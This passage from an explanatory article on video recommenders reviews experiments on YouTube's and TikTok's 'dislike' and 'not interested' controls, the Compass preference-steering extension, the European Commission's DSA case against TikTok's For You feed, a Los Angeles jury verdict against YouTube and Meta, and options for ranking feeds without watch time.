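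Between December 2021 and June 2022, the extension recorded about 568 million recommendations. Mozilla's main measure was the rate of bad recommendations, roughly those that resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* pools all pairs of rejected and recommended videos in a group, so volunteers who rejected many videos count for more. The researchers tried other ways of averaging and found no meaningful difference.

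According to Screen Rant, the dislike button cut unwanted recommendations by only 12%, and "don't recommend channel" cut them by 43%. People who would get 100 unwanted recommendations without a working button would still get 88 using the dislike button and 57 using "don't recommend channel".

Mozilla's conclusion that the controls don't really work seems fair for the dislike button but a bit harsh for the channel block. People who install RegretsReporter are probably unhappier with YouTube than most, but they were assigned to groups at random, so the comparison between buttons is a good one. However, volunteers went on watching whatever they liked, so the test can't show whether YouTube gave their button clicks little weight or whether their later viewing outweighed those clicks.

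The results are also old, and YouTube has changed both its recommender and its buttons since.

### Pressing it on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues came much closer to testing the conflict itself, in TikTok's phone app. They trained an account to receive cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying the data that the app had sent to TikTok. The copies started out alike and differed only in what they did next. Over the following 200 videos, cooking made up these shares of their feeds:

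| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts in the last row also watched the cooking videos, so they sent TikTok much the same implicit signal as those in the first row, but they pressed the button as well. The press easily outweighed that signal, and cooking videos fell to about the level that an account with no history would see.

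The researchers then compared skipping with pressing in 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing worked better in ten, with no clear difference in the other five.

In the next stage, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the videos, and the effect often wore off. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that stopped skipping a subject were soon getting more of it than copies that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Relapses were less common among accounts that had pressed the button, but still happened.

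Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the viewer. Someone who goes back to watching every cooking video may have taken up cooking again. Someone who pressed "not interested" on betting videos because they were losing money needs the request to hold at exactly the moment they start lingering. TikTok can't tell these people apart from their viewing. (Betting relapsed less often than the other two subjects.)

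The scripted accounts also pressed the button after every matching video, which hardly anyone does. TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, and some users may not know it exists. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined data on 27,000 Kuaishou users, who watched an average of 7,417 videos each during the data collection. Only about 29% gave negative feedback on at least one video.

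In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they marked posts as "not interested", more than used any other explicit signal, but some found that platforms responded slowly or not at all. The study also describes "intentional implicit feedback", in which people change their behaviour to steer the feed.

TikTok's other controls include keyword filters and a way to refresh the For You feed. A refresh removes an unwanted subject for a while, but the subject can come back if the new feed also learns from watch time.

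### Checking the feed against stated preferences

Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts designed to spare viewers from pressing buttons repeatedly. The viewer writes a preference in their own words, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands this into a list of matching topics. If it is unclear whether a video fits, Compass prompts the viewer on the spot and adjusts the list. It may also suggest a new preference, for example after the viewer dislikes a video game clip.

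Compass checks the Shorts that YouTube loads in advance and removes those that match an "Avoid" preference before the viewer reaches them. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it opens a background tab, searches for matching videos, and plays and likes them. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself.

Compass therefore gets YouTube to follow a stated preference largely by faking the behaviour that YouTube learns from.

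Barua and colleagues tested the system on 15 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used the full version. The other seven could write the same preferences but had to open a separate page to revise them or realign their feeds. Participants could complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| | Full Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
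| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Background steering runs, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The manual group barely used their controls, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well. One participant forgot that the system existed. This is the most useful result for platforms, because many of them already offer something like a settings page that people have to remember to visit.

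There was no significant difference between the versions for "Avoid" preferences, but the study had little chance of finding one because the manual version also hid videos that matched those preferences. The study can't show how well either version works compared with an ordinary feed.

Because the study had so few participants, the researchers call their findings suggestive. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could easily be chance. The feeds matched what people had asked for, but people mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. Few wrote preferences about how long or how compulsively they watched, so someone could get a feed that matched their requests perfectly and still watch late into the night.

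### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including the design of their recommenders, and Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has been investigating TikTok since February 2024.

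On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks both articles. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission argues that repeated exposure to such videos can damage people's mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

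According to a summary by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the Commission thinks that clicking "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to requests to see less. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time to recommend videos.

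This seems to contradict Kaplan and colleagues, who found that button presses outweighed full views, but both could be right. In the invented example above, a press outweighs the view it follows, but the next few views then outweigh the press. The Commission has also examined TikTok's internal data during the investigation, which outside researchers can't do, but its published summaries give no figures for the weights.

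Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos, but the company doesn't specify in the report how much repetition they allow. It rates the remaining risk as "Medium", partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. As Isola points out, those removals don't show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effect on the feed.

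An earlier preliminary finding, in February, covered the rest of the app. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It proposed phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks.

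TikTok rejects both findings. It called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless", Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. A TikTok spokesperson quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* calls the Commission's November statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control", but a button inside the share menu is hard to call intuitive.

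The European Commission's finding against TikTok is preliminary, so TikTok doesn't have to disable anything yet. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) describes the next steps. TikTok may inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

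The case could also end in a settlement. In October 2025, the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over how people report illegal content and appeal against moderation. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding 13 months later. TikTok settled a separate part of its own case, on advertising transparency, in the same way. A promise about watch time would be harder to check than a promise to cut clicks in a form.

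Isola says the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

American courts have approached the question through product design. The Los Angeles trial at which Cristos Goodrow defended YouTube's goals ended on 25 March 2026 with a verdict against YouTube and Meta. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said she had become addicted after starting to use YouTube at six and Instagram at nine.

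According to AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, jurors found that Meta and YouTube knew the design or operation of their platforms was or was likely to be dangerous to minors, and failed to warn adequately. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

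Google replied that the verdict misrepresents YouTube, which it called "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial and left the damages at $6 million (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). YouTube and Meta have appealed.

The jury did not decide whether a platform may rank videos by watch time. KGM's lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and Judge Kuhl told jurors to ignore the content KGM had watched. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but Kuhl ruled that it does not cover the companies' own design choices.

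The distinction between design and content works well enough for autoplay, which does the same thing whatever the video is. It is much harder to apply to ranking, because ranking consists of choosing content. A plaintiff who argued that watch-time ranking had filled her feed with videos she regretted would have to discuss the videos themselves. The appeal may clarify where design ends and content begins, but upholding the verdict would not by itself make it unlawful to use watch time as a ranking signal.

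American states have also put legal pressure on design. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most of them that it had deliberately designed addictive features.

### A feed without watch time

"Disabling viewing time" could mean several things. If TikTok stopped using seconds watched but kept using completion rates, little would change, because it could work out one from the other. To make a real difference, it would have to stop using completion rates too, and perhaps quick swipes.

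The For You feed would then have to rank by likes, comments, shares, follows and explicit requests. In the earlier invented example based on TikTok's formula, the argument clip beat the cookery clip 3.60 to 3.10 at the higher playtime weight. Without the playtime term, the cookery clip would win 2.10 to 1.60. But a ban on one signal would leave TikTok free to change the weights on the others, and raising the weight on comments from 20 to 80 would put the argument clip ahead again, 2.80 to 2.70.

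Likes have some advantages over watch time. A like takes a deliberate tap, and a person can watch forty minutes of arguments without tapping like on any of them. In Google's test of survey-trained ranking, likes rose along with satisfaction ratings. But people also press like to support a friend or a favourite star, and they do it while the video is still playing. If feeds were ranked by likes, creators would ask for them even more than they do now. No published experiment seems to have tested whether viewers think better the next day of a feed ranked by likes than of one ranked by watch time, so the claim that likes are a better guide to reflective preference is plausible but untested.

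The larger problem is that likes are scarce, and some viewers never give any. Without watch time, the system would have almost no information about a person who always watches bookbinding videos to the end but never presses a button. It would have to rely on what other people like, which mostly means popular videos. Dropping watch time should do less damage than removing personalisation altogether, as TipTop did, but it would still make recommendations worse for some viewers who had been happy with them.

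Quiet viewers could also lose skipping, the one control they do use. Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos in Kaplan and colleagues' first test, and viewers can do it without opening a menu. If TikTok ignored all viewing behaviour, swiping away from videos of arguments would no longer make them appear less often.

On YouTube's home page, dropping watch time without a good substitute could bring back the misleading thumbnails from when the site ranked videos by clicks. The Commission's proposal applies only to TikTok's feed, where videos play without a click.

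Platforms could offer the change as an option. Article 38 of the DSA already requires the largest platforms to provide at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, but that version ignores likes and follows as well as watch time. A switch that turned off only watch time would let people keep a feed personalised by signals they give deliberately, such as likes and follows. Most people would probably never find the switch, judging by how rarely the manual Compass group opened their settings, so the default would matter more than the option.

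A more modest rule would let platforms keep using watch time, but not to override an explicit request. If someone pressed "not interested" on betting videos, lingering on one later would not bring them back until the viewer lifted the request or, say, six months had passed. The platform would need to ask whether the person objects to the subject, the creator or just that video. The rule would not affect viewers who never press the button, and it addresses the relapses that Kaplan and colleagues found. On present evidence, it is easier to defend than removing watch time for everybody.

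But it would do little for the people the Commission is most worried about. A sixteen-year-old who lingers on videos about loneliness at one in the morning may not press "not interested", because at that moment the videos are interesting. For a few subjects like loneliness, TikTok could stop recommending more videos when someone watches for a long time, but still recommend fewer when someone swipes away quickly. Some viewers would lose out. For example, people who find comfort in videos about recovering from an eating disorder would have to search for them or follow their creators. TikTok would also have to decide which subjects belong on the list.
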